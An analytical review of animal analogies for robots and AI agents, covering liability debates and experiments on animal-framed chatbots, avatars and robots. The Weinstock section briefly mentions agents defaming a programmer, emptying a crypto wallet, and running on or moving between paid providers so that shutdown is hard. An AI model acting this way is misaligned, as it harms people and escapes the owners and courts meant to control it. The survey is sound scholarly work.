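*Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* offers a more direct solution, which is to set minimum standards. These could include a duty to monitor the robot, built-in emergency brakes, and continuing support and software patches. A designer, operator or user who failed to meet the standards would be liable, and one who met them would face only the ordinary rules. The standards apply to robots in general, so they don't depend on a comparison with animals.

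### Johnson and Verdicchio's critique

In *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) argue that comparing robots to animals does more harm than good. They accept that the two share some features, which the University of Bergen's summary of the paper lists as otherness, trainability, a capacity to make people attached to them, and the potential to help or harm. But they think the comparison misleads people about the moral status of robots, about liability, and about how the treatment of robots affects the treatment of humans.

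Johnson and Verdicchio argue that animals deserve moral concern because they can suffer, and that robots can't suffer. Future robots may have states that engineers label as suffering, but Johnson and Verdicchio think the word would only be a metaphor. Danaher replies that they assert this more than they argue for it. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so we have to judge both animals and robots by their behaviour. If a robot consistently behaved as a sentient animal does, Danaher would give it moral status. He doesn't claim that current robots meet this standard.

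Danaher is right that the matter can't be settled by definition, but his standard is too easy for a manufacturer to meet. A puppy's whimper is evidence of pain partly because nobody designed it to win sympathy, whereas a robot's maker may have added a whimper for that purpose. The whimper would then be better evidence of the maker's marketing than of the robot's feelings. Danaher's standard leaves out such evidence about the robot's origins because it considers only behaviour.

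Johnson and Verdicchio agree that owners and manufacturers shouldn't escape liability, but they think the comparison with animals is the wrong way to reach that conclusion. An animal's owner trains a creature that nature provided, while people design every part of a robot, write its software and oversee its learning. In their view, strict liability and negligence are relevant because robots are "manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability". The philosopher John Sullins compared robots with guide dogs when discussing how responsibility might be shared. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that machines are direct products of human engineering and shouldn't carry even part of the moral responsibility.

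Danaher answers that the line between natural and artificial is blurred, since people have bred domestic animals for generations and robot designers inherit much of their technology from others. He also doubts that anyone fully understands a modern robot, because large teams assemble it from existing parts and some of its software is opaque. Neural networks support this second reply. Johnson and Verdicchio described a robot's software as instructions written by human coders, but nobody writes the individual numbers that determine what a neural network does. Still, a maker can test a robot thousands of times before selling it and alter every copy afterwards, and that control is a good reason to hold the maker responsible, even if the maker can't explain every movement.

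Danaher also defends the comparison as a way to persuade people. Someone who thinks autonomy excuses manufacturers may reconsider when reminded that the owner of a runaway horse must still pay for the damage. This is the best use of the comparison in the debate, although it proves only that autonomy is no excuse and leaves open how a court should divide damages between owner and maker.

Danaher concludes that an animal's moral status limits how much control society demands of its owner. The neuroscientist José Delgado once implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio transmitter to stop it from charging at him. The law could require every dog owner to carry a similar device, which would prevent some bites, but most people would consider it cruel. There is no obvious objection to requiring an emergency brake on a robot if it is a product, but lawmakers who took the comparison with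 a dog literally might settle for the much weaker control that people have over dogs.

The third part of the critique addresses a worry, held by Darling and some other ethicists, that cruelty to robots could encourage cruelty more generally, including towards people, as many believe cruelty to animals does. Johnson and Verdicchio doubt the evidence even for animals, since farmers and abattoir workers harm animals in their jobs without becoming violent towards people. They add that if cruelty to robots does have this effect, society could restrict how robots are designed. Makers could avoid human-like looks and signs of suffering, which isn't possible with animals.

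Danaher agrees that the comparison with animals is unnecessary here. Whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to humans is a factual question about robots, and he expects the answer to be hard to find, as it has been for violent video games. He is less confident about the design solution, because people tend to humanise anything that appears to act for itself, as robots do almost by definition, and some companies want to build machines that seem to suffer. Having a robot remind its users that it feels nothing might help, but Danaher wants researchers to test this first.

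### Pomeranians, wolves and AI agents

The same comparison has spread from robots to AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) lists animals alongside products and slaves as possible legal analogies. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Analogues* presents the relationship between animal and owner as an alternative to giving AI systems limited legal personhood like a corporation's.

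Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, gives the most detailed version of the animal analogy. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and by how domesticated they are, meaning how much someone controls them and is accountable for them.

| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticated | Pomeranian: an Air Canada chatbot offered a discount that the airline didn't want to honour | Pit bull: a military AI system |
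| Wild | Fox: an agent spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent empties someone's crypto wallet |

Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but a wolf has no owner to sue. Weinstock thinks AI equivalents of wolves could appear when agents delegate work to other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can trace the harm to a person. An agent that keeps running after its task has ended would be more like a stray dog.

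The framework sorts cases clearly, but animal law does little to resolve the hardest ones. The Canadian tribunal decided the Air Canada case under ordinary negligence law, without needing an animal analogy. For wolves, animal law gives the victim no remedy, so Weinstock has to look elsewhere. He suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that lacks a digital "dog collar" identifying its owner, and that a shop could let agents browse but not buy. He also raises the possibility of letting people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a corporation.

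Unlike a real wolf, which finds its own food, an AI agent needs computing power that somebody supplies. Even if nobody knows who started the agent, a court may be able to identify the company running the servers and order it to shut the agent down. This becomes harder if the agent moves between providers and pays them in cryptocurrency.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes a new law modelled on the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales. The user of an AI agent would count as its keeper. An agent might count as a "dangerous species" if it had known criminal features, lacked safeguards or used an inadequately tested open-source model. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be strictly liable. Krook also acknowledges the main weakness, which is that a user would not be liable the first time an agent misbehaved, because the user would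 have had no warning.

The 1971 Act suggests a solution. It makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable without proof that the keeper knew of the danger, and requires that proof only for other animals. A law on AI agents could do the same, classifying agents as dangerous based on what they can access instead of how they have behaved. Weinstock points out that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. A user who connects an agent to a bank account knows about that access from the start, even if the agent has never made a mistake.

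Henderson opposes strict liability for all AI harms, partly because the risks vary so much. An AI treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. A law that distinguished between safer and more dangerous AI systems, as between Pomeranians and wolves, would avoid this objection. But Henderson also argues that no current theory of tort law (the law of compensation for harm) can justify a separate system for AI, and that objection would still apply. If an ordinary program and an AI agent each empty the same bank account, it isn't obvious why only one victim should have to prove carelessness.

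Other recent writers disagree about how much the law needs to change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes growing doubts about whether rules designed for human decisions and predictable causes can deal with AI agents. An article in Lawfare argues that these agents may resemble traditional products far more than people assume, and that negligence and product liability law can, with some adjustments, deal with them. The case for treating agents as products seems stronger where an identifiable company sells the agent and can change its behaviour. The animal comparison is most useful when a user has modified an open-source agent and deployed it, because the user then has the kind of control an owner has over a dog.

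### What people judge

Courts decide who pays for the harm, but users and bystanders also judge who is at fault, and their judgments may affect whether they complain to the company, keep using the machine or supervise it more closely. The survey of perceived mind by Gray, Gray and Wegner suggests that an animal framing should reduce the blame on the machine by making it seem less able to plan. It does not show whether that blame would move to the owner or the maker.

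The closest evidence on descriptions comes from Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, although the study did not present the AI as an animal. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and analysed answers from the 122 who finished the study and remembered the story adequately. The students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" when it recommended the cure, while in the instrument version the recommendation "was generated by" a system the company had designed.

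Students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on a scale from 1 to 100. The averages were almost the same in both groups.

| Average responsibility | Agent version (57 students) | Instrument version (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.89 | 49.14 |
| The company | 72.07 | 69.29 |
| The patients | 42.82 | 42.09 |

Petersen and Almor considered these averages uninformative because the ratings clustered at points such as 0, 50 and 100. Using regression models suited to such data, they found that students who reported little experience with AI held the AI more responsible in the agent version than in the instrument version, while those who reported more experience did not (p = 0.032 for the difference in effect). They also reported that students held the company less responsible in the agent version (p = 0.036), particularly if they had more experience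 with AI. They concluded that describing AI as an agent can let companies avoid blame.

That conclusion is too strong for these data. The company's average was slightly higher in the agent version, but the conclusion requires it to be lower. When a model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, the separate figure for wording normally applies only at one level of experience, so it isn't evidence that everyone blamed the company less. The study was also small. By a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings, a true difference would have had to be about 12 points for the company or 18 for the AI for a simple comparison of averages to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

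The two versions differed in more than grammar, since only the agent version explicitly mentioned an error. Both called the system "Dr. A.I.", which may have made it seem human even to students in the instrument group. The blame students gave the AI varied more clearly with their experience of AI, averaging 59.64 in the least experienced quarter and 33.83 in the most experienced. Familiarity may therefore affect blame much more than the choice of verbs does, although experience wasn't randomly assigned and could reflect other differences between the students.

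Chen's (2025) master's thesis, *How Avatar–Communication Style Match Shapes Customer Perception and Intention in Service Failures*, tested animal-like avatars on customer-service chatbots handling a service failure. Chen varied the avatar and whether the chatbot communicated in a sociable or task-focused style, and collected 276 valid responses. Animal-like avatars made the chatbot seem more competent, the opposite of what Chen had predicted. Chen suggests that the avatars exceeded customers' expectations because they were novel and appealing. A sociable style made the chatbot seem warmer, but matching the style to the avatar made no detectable difference.

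Customers who saw the chatbot as warmer or more competent were more satisfied with how it handled the failure and thought better of the brand. These outcomes don't measure blame, because a customer can be satisfied with an apology and still hold the company fully responsible, or can like the chatbot so much that the original failure seems less serious. Chen's result counts against a simple version of the prediction about perceived mind, because an animal look evidently doesn't always make a machine seem less capable. But competence isn't the same as agency, and people may think a cartoon dog is good at finding a lost parcel without thinking it can make moral choices.

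### Owner or maker?

There seems to be no published experiment in which people divide the blame for an injury between a robot's owner and its maker after seeing the robot presented as either an animal or a human. Matsui and Koike's study comes closest to comparing the two presentations, but its animal and human figures appeared on a screen, so it can't establish how people would judge the owner of a robot that runs into someone.

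The most important effect of calling a robot a pet could be on how people divide blame between its owner and its maker. People usually blame a dog's owner and seldom think about its breeder. If they carry this habit over to machines, calling a robot a dog could shift blame from the company to the customer, even if nobody blames the robot any less. A company might then benefit from marketing a poorly tested robot as a pet. Chen's satisfaction ratings can't show such a shift. Neither can the Dr. A.I. study, because it included no owner and its questions covered only the AI, the company and the patients.

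Researchers could test this with the accident at the front door. Each group would read about the same robot and the same broken wrist, but the robot would be described as a "robot dog", a "robot butler" or a "mobile home device". Participants would divide 100 points of blame between the owner, the maker, the robot and the visitor. If their answers varied as much as the company ratings in the Dr. A.I. study, detecting a 5-point difference between two descriptions would take about 330 people per group.

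Half the participants should also read that the owner had seen the robot knock someone over before. If the word "dog" increases the owner's share of the blame only after this warning, people are reasoning much as the New York court does. If it does so without the warning, they are blaming the owner for a risk that perhaps only the maker could have known about.

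## Experiments with chatbots and assistants presented as animals

Researchers can present a chatbot as an animal by changing only its picture and greeting, so they can easily test the prediction that people will defer less to a chatbot dog than to a chatbot professional. Most experiments have instead measured things like how much people enjoy the chatbot, how much they say they trust it, or whether they would choose it. Experiments that count how often people follow an animal-styled assistant's advice are hard to find, even among studies from 2025 and 2026.

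### Six versions of one chatbot

Jung and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They took their framings from the Great Chain of Being, a traditional ranking with God at the top, followed by humans, animals, plants and objects. Their chatbot appeared as God, a trained professional, a dog, an avocado or a book, or had no picture or character. They recruited 341 workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participation, and each worker used one version, with 55 to 59 people in each group.

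About half of the workers looked at photographs of birds and classified their beaks. The rest searched Wikipedia for a bird's order, family, genus or species. After ten required questions, workers could leave or answer up to 26 more for four pence each. The chatbot occasionally reminded them that they could stop. Workers then filled in questionnaires about engagement, enjoyment, mental load and trust.

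Workers who used the dog reported more engagement and enjoyment than workers who used the book. On a scale from 1 to 5, engagement ratings were 3.95 for the dog and 3.56 for the book in the beak task, and 3.86 and 3.52 in the Wikipedia task. Enjoyment ratings were 3.92 for the dog and 3.33 for the book in the beak task, and 3.74 and 3.12 in the Wikipedia task. With the tasks combined, both differences were significant (p = .001) and moderate in size (r = .32). Jung and colleagues used a significance threshold of .008, which is .05 divided by six. Six groups make 15 pairs, so a proper correction would divide by 15 and give a threshold of about .003, but both differences are significant at that threshold too.

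This result is not entirely due to the dog, which did not differ significantly on either measure from the professional or from the version with no character, whose enjoyment ratings were 4.06 and 3.67. The book seems to have been unusually dull. This study gives developers no reason to expect that adding a cartoon dog to a plain chat window would make users enjoy it more.

Average mental load was higher with the dog (23.5 and 25.2 out of 100) than with the book (17.5 and 18.8), but the comparison had a p-value of .018, which misses even the looser threshold. Jung and colleagues leave this result out of their summary of significant results, yet they write in their discussion that the dog caused a higher load, perhaps because it drew workers' attention away from the task. Such a distraction would matter for oversight, since it would leave people less attention for checking the character's work.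 The six groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or speed.

### Why trust barely changed

| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Beak task | Wikipedia task |
|---|---|---|
| God | 3.67 | 3.50 |
| Trained professional | 3.72 | 3.45 |
| Dog | 3.48 | 3.70 |
| Avocado | 3.64 | 3.48 |
| Book | 3.33 | 3.43 |
| No character | 3.52 | 3.46 |

The dog scored lower than the professional in one task and higher in the other, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = .779).

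The groups were too small to reliably detect modest effects. With about 57 people in each, a comparison of two framings has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, or nearly half a point on this scale. But the results make a large effect unlikely. Averaged over the two tasks, the dog and the professional both scored about 3.59, and a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings suggests the true difference is probably no more than a third of a point in either direction.

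Even so, this is weak evidence that people trust a dog as much as a professional. Workers didn't trust God significantly more than the book either, which suggests that the experiment gave them little reason to think about trust. The chatbot acted only as a moderator, passing on the researchers' request, presenting the questions and collecting the answers. It never suggested answers, so the study didn't test whether workers would rely on it, and the accuracy figures measure how well they did the task by themselves.

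The choice of characters may also have hidden an effect. Jung and colleagues wanted every character except God to seem warm and competent, because earlier research had linked these qualities to people's attitudes towards AI systems. They chose the dog and the professional from earlier studies, and the avocado and the book after asking online workers to rate five plants and five objects. The book scored 5.45 out of 7 for competence in these ratings. Matching the characters made the comparison fairer in one way, but it would have removed much of the effect if an animal framing lowers trust mainly by making a system look less competent. In that case, an animal that people consider less competent than a dog, such as a goldfish, might have lowered trust more.

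The optional questions could have shown whether people find it harder to stop interacting with a dog than with a book, but Jung and colleagues report no comparison of how many each group answered. That comparison would have added a measure of behaviour to a study that relies mostly on questionnaires.

Jung and colleagues review earlier avatar studies, which had conflicting results. Kristine Nowak and Christian Rauh compared human, animal and object avatars and found that people considered the more human-like ones more credible. In Nowak's earlier research with Frank Biocca, less human-like images seemed more credible and likeable.

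### A bear that writes advertising copy

In *Beyond humans*, Poirier, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied whether people would choose an animal-styled AI, whereas the workers in the bird study had no choice of chatbot. The researchers call such designs "zoonotic". Over seven studies, they compared AI services represented by animals with AI services represented by robots. In each case the alternative was a human provider.

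*Consumers more likely to accept advice from an AI animal* (University College Dublin, 2023) reports that in the first three studies it describes, people were less likely to choose an AI over a human when an animal represented the AI than when a humanoid robot did. The animals included a bear that helped with copywriting, a tiger that helped with fitness, and a parrot. A fourth study traced the reluctance to the difficulty of connecting the animal with the task. People can easily picture a robot doing computer work, but they have to think harder about why a bear would write advertisements, and the extra effort seems to put them off.

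The next study supported this explanation, as people found an animal easier to accept when it suited the job, such as a cheetah giving running advice. In the last study, the preference reversed when the task seemed fun, and people accepted the animal more readily than the humanoid robot. UCD's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it's hard to judge how many customers a company would lose by using an animal assistant.

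*Public acceptance of cybernetic avatars in the service sector*, a survey about robots in Dubai, found a similar reluctance. Only 39% of respondents accepted animal-looking robots in customer service, while 61% accepted robotic ones with strongly human-like features.

This direct comparison of an animal framing with a robot framing may not reveal much about animals as such, because a robot is the typical picture of an AI and almost anything else could seem odd. Testing an unusual object would show whether people object to the animal or to the surprise. If the result comes from difficulty connecting the picture with the task, an AI copywriter represented by a teapot should be penalized as much as one represented by a bear. The cheetah result makes surprise the more likely explanation, because people had less trouble with an animal when they could see why it was there.

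The bird study provides weak evidence in the same direction. The dog had boasted that it was good at finding things, and it received higher trust ratings than the professional only in the task that involved finding information. But a difference this large between the two tasks would appear by chance about one time in seven, and nobody had predicted it.

UCD's headline is about accepting advice, but the outcome in the abstract of Poirier and colleagues' paper is choosing an AI over a human provider. An assistant's design could affect the two differently. Suppose 40 out of 100 customers would choose a robot-styled assistant over a person, but only 25 would choose the bear. Those 25 are probably keener on AI than the average customer, and they might follow the bear's advice more readily than the 40 follow the robot's. A company that compared only its existing users might conclude that bears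 make people rely on AI, when the difference arose because more of the doubtful customers had chosen a person instead.

The findings still suggest a risk to calibration. The same language model could write both the cheetah's and the bear's training plans, with the same mistakes in each. If people prefer the cheetah's plan because cheetahs run fast, they are responding to something unrelated to the plan's quality. UCD quotes one of the researchers, Anshu Suri, advising managers to match the species to the service and to emphasise the entertaining side of the task. This may be good marketing, but for a medical or financial assistant it could attract users without helping them judge when to check its work.

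### Choosing an animal or inventing a character

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested avatars for a companion chatbot. They analysed data from 162 US adults who each chatted with it for ten minutes. One group saw no avatar, another picked an animal from a gallery, and the third described any character they liked, which an image generator then drew.

People who invented a character reported more rapport with the chatbot (3.96 out of 5) than people who picked a ready-made animal (3.53 out of 5; p = .013). Neither group differed significantly from the group with no avatar. Trust didn't vary significantly with the avatar (p = .089).

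A quick reading of these numbers might suggest that animals harm rapport. The experiment can't show this, for several reasons:

- The invented characters could be animals too. Brandt and Wang's own example is "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses".
- The third group differed from the second in the work they put in as well as in the pictures they saw. Brandt and Wang think the work is what mattered, because people value things they have helped to make.
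- No group had a ready-made human, robot or tool to compare with the ready-made animals.
- The researchers write that the first group saw no avatar, but a figure caption describes a white dog as the chatbot's default persona in the interface. If that dog appeared in the first group's chats, the study had no group without an animal.

The rapport result needs some caution because it was the only significant effect of avatar type among the seven outcomes Brandt and Wang measured. If avatar type affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the seven would still produce a p-value this low about 9% of the time.

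People with ready-made animals were more likely to talk with the chatbot about the AI system itself. Brandt and Wang treat this as a sign of detachment, and these conversations tended to have the lowest rapport, although that link was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Detachment is a commercial problem for a companion app, but it could be useful in a system that needs supervision, since a person who asks how the chatbot works may also be more willing to question its answers. This is only a guess, because the experiment contained no wrong answers for anyone to catch.

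Designers could easily adapt the study to measure the effect of an animal picture. They would assign each person in one set of groups a ready-made animal, human or gadget, all drawn in the same style. People in a second set of groups would design their own animal, human or gadget. The difference between the two sets would measure the effect of designing the picture oneself, and the differences within each set would measure the effect of the framing.

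### Cuteness

If presenting an assistant as an animal affects users, cuteness may be part of the reason. Research on cuteness usually starts from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's idea of baby schema, a set of infant features, such as a round face and large eyes, that makes people want to care for whatever has them. Puppies have these features, but designers can also give them to a speaker or a cartoon blob.

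*The cuter, the better?* links the perceived cuteness of AI voice assistants to a stronger intention to buy them. It also cites earlier research in which baby-like features affected how trustworthy people considered social robots, and a cute appearance increased empathy and trust in the brand. Together, these findings suggest that people may trust a cute assistant more than the quality of its answers justifies.

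These experiments don't show that an animal framing itself increases trust. The trust may come from the animal's cuteness, in which case an animal without baby-like features, such as a vulture, would not increase it. Intention to buy is also a poor guide to reliance, since people might buy a charming voice assistant and then use it only for minor tasks such as checking the weather. And when participants rate cuteness themselves, those who already like a product may call it cute because they like it.

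Chen's service-failure experiment can't separate the effects of cuteness and animal form, because it had no equally appealing version that wasn't an animal. A simple experiment could separate them by comparing a cute dog, a plain-looking dog, a cute gadget and a plain gadget. If both cute versions gained trust and neither plain one did, developers could focus on eyes and proportions rather than on whether the design is an animal.

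### Whether people take the advice

Research on human-like assistants gives some idea of what a proper test of animal framings might find. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found mixed results among experiments that gave AI systems human-like qualities. Several experiments found no significant effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions. In one, presenting the system as human had an effect on people's acceptance of its advice only when the analysis controlled for perceived competence. A framing may therefore influence advice-taking in more than one way, and these effects may cancel out. An animal framing could, for example, make an assistant seem less expert but also less likely to have a hidden motive.

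An AI system's appearance may also affect stated trust and actual use differently. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes an experiment in which the same automated adviser appeared either as a realistic humanoid robot or as a disembodied camera eye. The model behind the experiment predicts that people may rate the humanoid as more trustworthy but will be no better at deciding when to use its advice, because its appearance doesn't indicate how reliable it is.

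Applied to animals, this conflicts with Lum's argument that people know the limits of animals and will apply that knowledge to an animal-like machine. If Lum is right, people should reject more of the wrong advice from an assistant presented as a dog, without rejecting much more of its right advice. If appearance carries no useful information, people may rate the dog differently from a humanoid on questionnaires, but they will be no better at telling its good advice from its bad. The second prediction seems more plausible for chatbots because their mistakes are so unlike a dog's.

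The best template for an experiment on animal framing is probably *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studied advice from panels of AI systems. In one comparison, some people received advice from three plain AI advisers, and others from three advisers with human names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. They used the advice to make judgements about income, reoffending and dating. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of panel in any task. The human-like groups had only 27 to 31 people per task, so if the plain groups were about as large, the comparison would probably have detected only differences of around 0.7 standard deviations or more.

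Reliance can also change without affecting accuracy, so the study measured it separately. Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. One user follows all the advice and makes 70 correct decisions. Another rejects 20 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, follows the other 60, and also makes 70 correct decisions. The second user relies on the adviser far less and catches 20 of its 30 mistakes.

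The studies that used animals did not measure reliance, and the study that measured reliance used no animals.

| Study | Framing | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Dog | God, professional, avocado, book, no character | Engagement, enjoyment, mental load, stated trust | More engaging and enjoyable than the book; no significant difference in trust |
| Poirier and colleagues | Bear, tiger, cheetah and other animals | Robot-styled AI | Choosing the AI over a human provider | Less likely with an animal; easier to accept if the animal suited the task; reversed for fun tasks |
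| Brandt and Wang | Ready-made animal avatars | User-made avatars of any kind, no avatar | Rapport, stated trust and five other ratings | Less rapport than with user-made avatars; no significant difference in trust |
| *The cuter, the better?* | Cute voice assistants, not necessarily animals | Less cute assistants | Intention to buy | Higher for cuter assistants |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | Human-like AI advisers | Plain AI advisers | Accuracy and reliance | No significant difference in accuracy |

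An animal version of the advice study would need few changes. The researchers could present the same adviser as a dog, a professional or a plain program, and make some of its advice wrong. They would record each person's answer before and after the advice and count how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, which is a direct measure of harmful deference.

### A dog that speaks in full sentences

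A chatbot presented as an animal still has to talk, which is a problem for these experiments. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of research, argues that responsive and consistent conversation may be enough to make children treat a chatbot as human-like, whatever it looks like. It warns designers that a robot face or a machine-like interface may do less than they hope to prevent this. Adults may respond less strongly than children.

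Jung and colleagues recognise the difficulty in their own study. Their dog opened with a bark but then spoke ordinary English, and its conversation had the same structure as those of the professional and the avocado. Workers may have felt that they were talking to much the same speaker in all six personas, which would also help explain the similar trust ratings. Brandt and Wang's results fit this explanation. Their chatbot either kept one style of speaking or copied the user's, and this difference affected three of their seven outcomes, including how human-like the chatbot seemed. The avatar affected only one.

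An experimenter could strengthen the framing by changing how the assistant communicates. An assistant presented as a dog might give short answers, fetch a source instead of explaining it, and whine when its confidence was low. But the whine gives users information about the assistant's reliability that the plain version lacks. If those users caught more errors, the whine alone could explain the improvement, and a plain program that displayed "low confidence" might do just as well. Experimenters could attribute the improvement to the dog framing only if the plain version gave the same signal in its own form.

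Keeping a language model in character is another obstacle. *Pet-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models can play electronic pets on social networks, and it lists inconsistent personas and limited memory of past events among the problems with existing electronic pets. It assesses the models' performance but not users' reactions. An experimenter would need to measure both, because if a chatbot presented as a dog stops acting like one after a few replies, a finding of no effect could just mean that users had stopped thinking of it as a dog.

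## Experiments on what people expect from animal-like robots

An animal framing may affect people more when the AI is a robot than when it is a chatbot, because a robot dog can keep quiet, walk on four legs and follow its user. Lum claims that people will apply what they know of animals' limits to animal-like machines. For this to be true, an animal-like body must at least lower expectations. Researchers have measured such expectations several times, mostly with pictures and videos, but have rarely measured reliance. Nobody seems to have tested whether people are less likely to obey or take advice from an animal-shaped robot than a human-shaped one.

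### First impressions of 165 robots

In the largest study, *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments*, Dennler, Ruan and colleagues (2021) collected pictures of 165 social robots and ran three online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 382 people named the persons, animals, plants, characters or objects that each robot looked like. The researchers used the most common answers to classify 46 robots as human-like, 28 as animal-like and 91 as mechanical. In the second survey, 803 people rated the robots' social qualities, such as warmth and competence, and in the third, 805 people rated what the robots could probably do.

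| Average rating (0 is neutral) | Human-like | Animal-like | Mechanical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.83 |
| Competence | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Discomfort | −0.31 | −0.73 | −0.57 |
| Seeing, hearing and interpreting | 0.95 | −0.14 | 0.26 |
| Non-verbal communication | −0.33 | −1.06 | −0.91 |

People expected animal-like robots to be less competent and less perceptive than human-like or mechanical robots. The gap in perception was the largest. A randomly chosen rating of a human-like robot would be higher than one of an animal-like robot about 70% of the time for perception, about 63% for non-verbal communication and about 58% for competence, where 50% would mean no difference. (These figures are converted from the published effect sizes and assume that the ratings follow a bell curve.) The paper's text ranks mechanical robots below animal-like ones on communication, which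 contradicts its own averages, so that comparison is best ignored.

These ratings give little support to the common view that people see animal-like robots as warm. A random animal-like robot would get a higher warmth rating than a random mechanical one only about 54% of the time, and people on average disagreed that any of the three groups was warm. The animal-like robots caused the least discomfort, though.

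An animal-like body seems to go with lower expectations, and Lum's argument depends on this. But the robots in the survey differed in more than body type. The researchers found some of them by searching for "Robot Pet" and "Social Robot Animal", and people may expect little of a robot pet because it is a pet. Size could also matter, since taller robots tended to get higher ratings for competence and perception. A comparison of a small robot dog with a small humanoid might show a much smaller gap.

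Low expectations can also be wrong. A robot cat with a good camera and microphone may record far more of a household than its owner expects, and an owner who thinks it detects almost nothing has little reason to check where the recordings go.

The same survey provides some indirect evidence about deference. People rated whether each robot seemed like a subordinate, a peer or a superior, and robots that seemed more capable also tended to seem higher in rank (correlations from 0.51 to 0.64). This is a reason to expect less deference to animal-like robots, but judging a robot's rank from two photographs is very different from obeying its instructions. Dennler and colleagues describe their findings as "priors", meaning expectations that people hold before dealing with the robot.

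### Closer to a real animal

People had higher expectations of a dog-like robot's perception and expressiveness when it looked more like a real dog. Among cat-like robots, the more realistic ones drew higher expectations of movement and touch instead. Covering a robot dog in fur may therefore lead people to think it sees and hears better, although the fur has no effect on its sensors.

*The Uncanny Valley Effect in Zoomorphic Robots* (Löffler, Dörrenbächer and Hassenzahl, 2020) reported a U-shaped relation between animal likeness and liking, with people preferring robots that resemble animals slightly or very closely to those in between. In a related online study, *The uncanny valley of the virtual animal robot*, 162 people rated six virtual pandas and found the robot panda less familiar, attractive and natural. Neither result is much evidence about trust. In the survey of 165 robots, how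 much people liked a robot was not strongly correlated with what they thought it could do, so a company can't assume that customers who find its robot dog charming have modest expectations of it.

### Reading what the machine is doing

A supervisor needs to know a machine's state before intervening. Someone working beside a robot arm might reach into its workspace thinking it has shut down when it is only waiting for a command. Dogs communicate a lot through posture and movement, and many people can read them, so similar signals from a robot might help.

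Sauer, Sauer and Mertens (2021), in *Zoomorphic Gestures for Communicating Cobot States*, compared dog-like gestures with abstract gestures and coloured lights on the same industrial arm, which hands fuses to a worker. The arm signalled five states: greeting the user, offering a part, waiting for a command, reporting an empty container and shutting down. For the dog-like gestures, they treated the arm's camera as the dog's eyes and its gripper as the snout, and copied movements that dogs make in similar situations.

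In the main experiment, 214 people watched videos of the arm and chose the meaning of each signal from seven options. They were right 58.0% of the time with dog-like gestures, 58.5% with abstract gestures and 38.8% with lights, compared with 14.3% expected from guessing. Making the gestures dog-like did not improve accuracy. Movement may have helped, but this is uncertain because the gesture videos showed more of the surrounding task than the light videos did.

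People nevertheless preferred the dog-like gestures, with 56.1% choosing them as their favourite, against 21.1% for abstract gestures and 16.8% for lights. They also rated the dog-like gestures as more intuitive than the abstract ones, although they had understood both equally well. A company that relied on user ratings would conclude that the dog-like gestures were clearer.

An earlier experiment with 93 people measured impressions of the arm. The type of signal accounted for about 31% of the variation in how alive the arm seemed, but less than 5% of the variation in perceived safety. The dog-like version seemed by far the most alive. It also had the lowest average safety rating, though this was still 3.41 out of 5. Sauer and colleagues think its larger and less robot-like movements made people more anxious. Some anxiety may be useful near an industrial arm, but the study can't show whether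 it made anyone more careful, because participants watched a video.

An accuracy of 58% is too low for a safety signal, since it means an untrained viewer misread about two of the five states. Training would presumably improve all three versions. Lights can stay on, whereas a supervisor who looks away during a gesture may miss it. Sauer and colleagues deliberately left safety out of their study and suggest that the gestures suit novices best. Some participants thought experienced workers would find the gestures annoying, and they could slow down the work.

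*Can Quadruped Guide Robots be Used as Guide Dogs?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared a four-legged robot with a wheeled one as guides for 15 blind or low-vision people and eight blindfolded sighted people. Each participant tried both robots, which were steered by a hidden operator. The study therefore compared an animal-like machine with a tool-like one, though the two also differed in noise and smoothness. The nine people who walked outdoors trusted the wheeled robot significantly more on a questionnaire, and most of the 14 who walked indoors also trusted it more.

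One participant lost confidence because the robot dog "seemed to be hesitating". Wang and colleagues suggest that people automatically interpret an animal-like machine as an animal, and so mistake an uneven gait for hesitation. A handler who treated a robot's ordinary gait like a guide dog's refusal to proceed would keep stopping needlessly.

People can also interpret the same posture differently. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) had 21 people walk past the four-legged robot Spot, which either stood tall with its arm raised or crept along with bent legs. Participants rated the low posture as safer, at 3.5 out of 5 against 3.2 for the tall one. But one participant thought the crouch looked like a stalking animal that might pounce, and preferred the tall posture.

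### When the robot is in the room

Most of these expectations come from people looking at a screen. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, tested whether such effects last when people meet the robot in person. They described NAO, a small human-shaped robot, as having either more or less of a mind, but did not test an animal framing.

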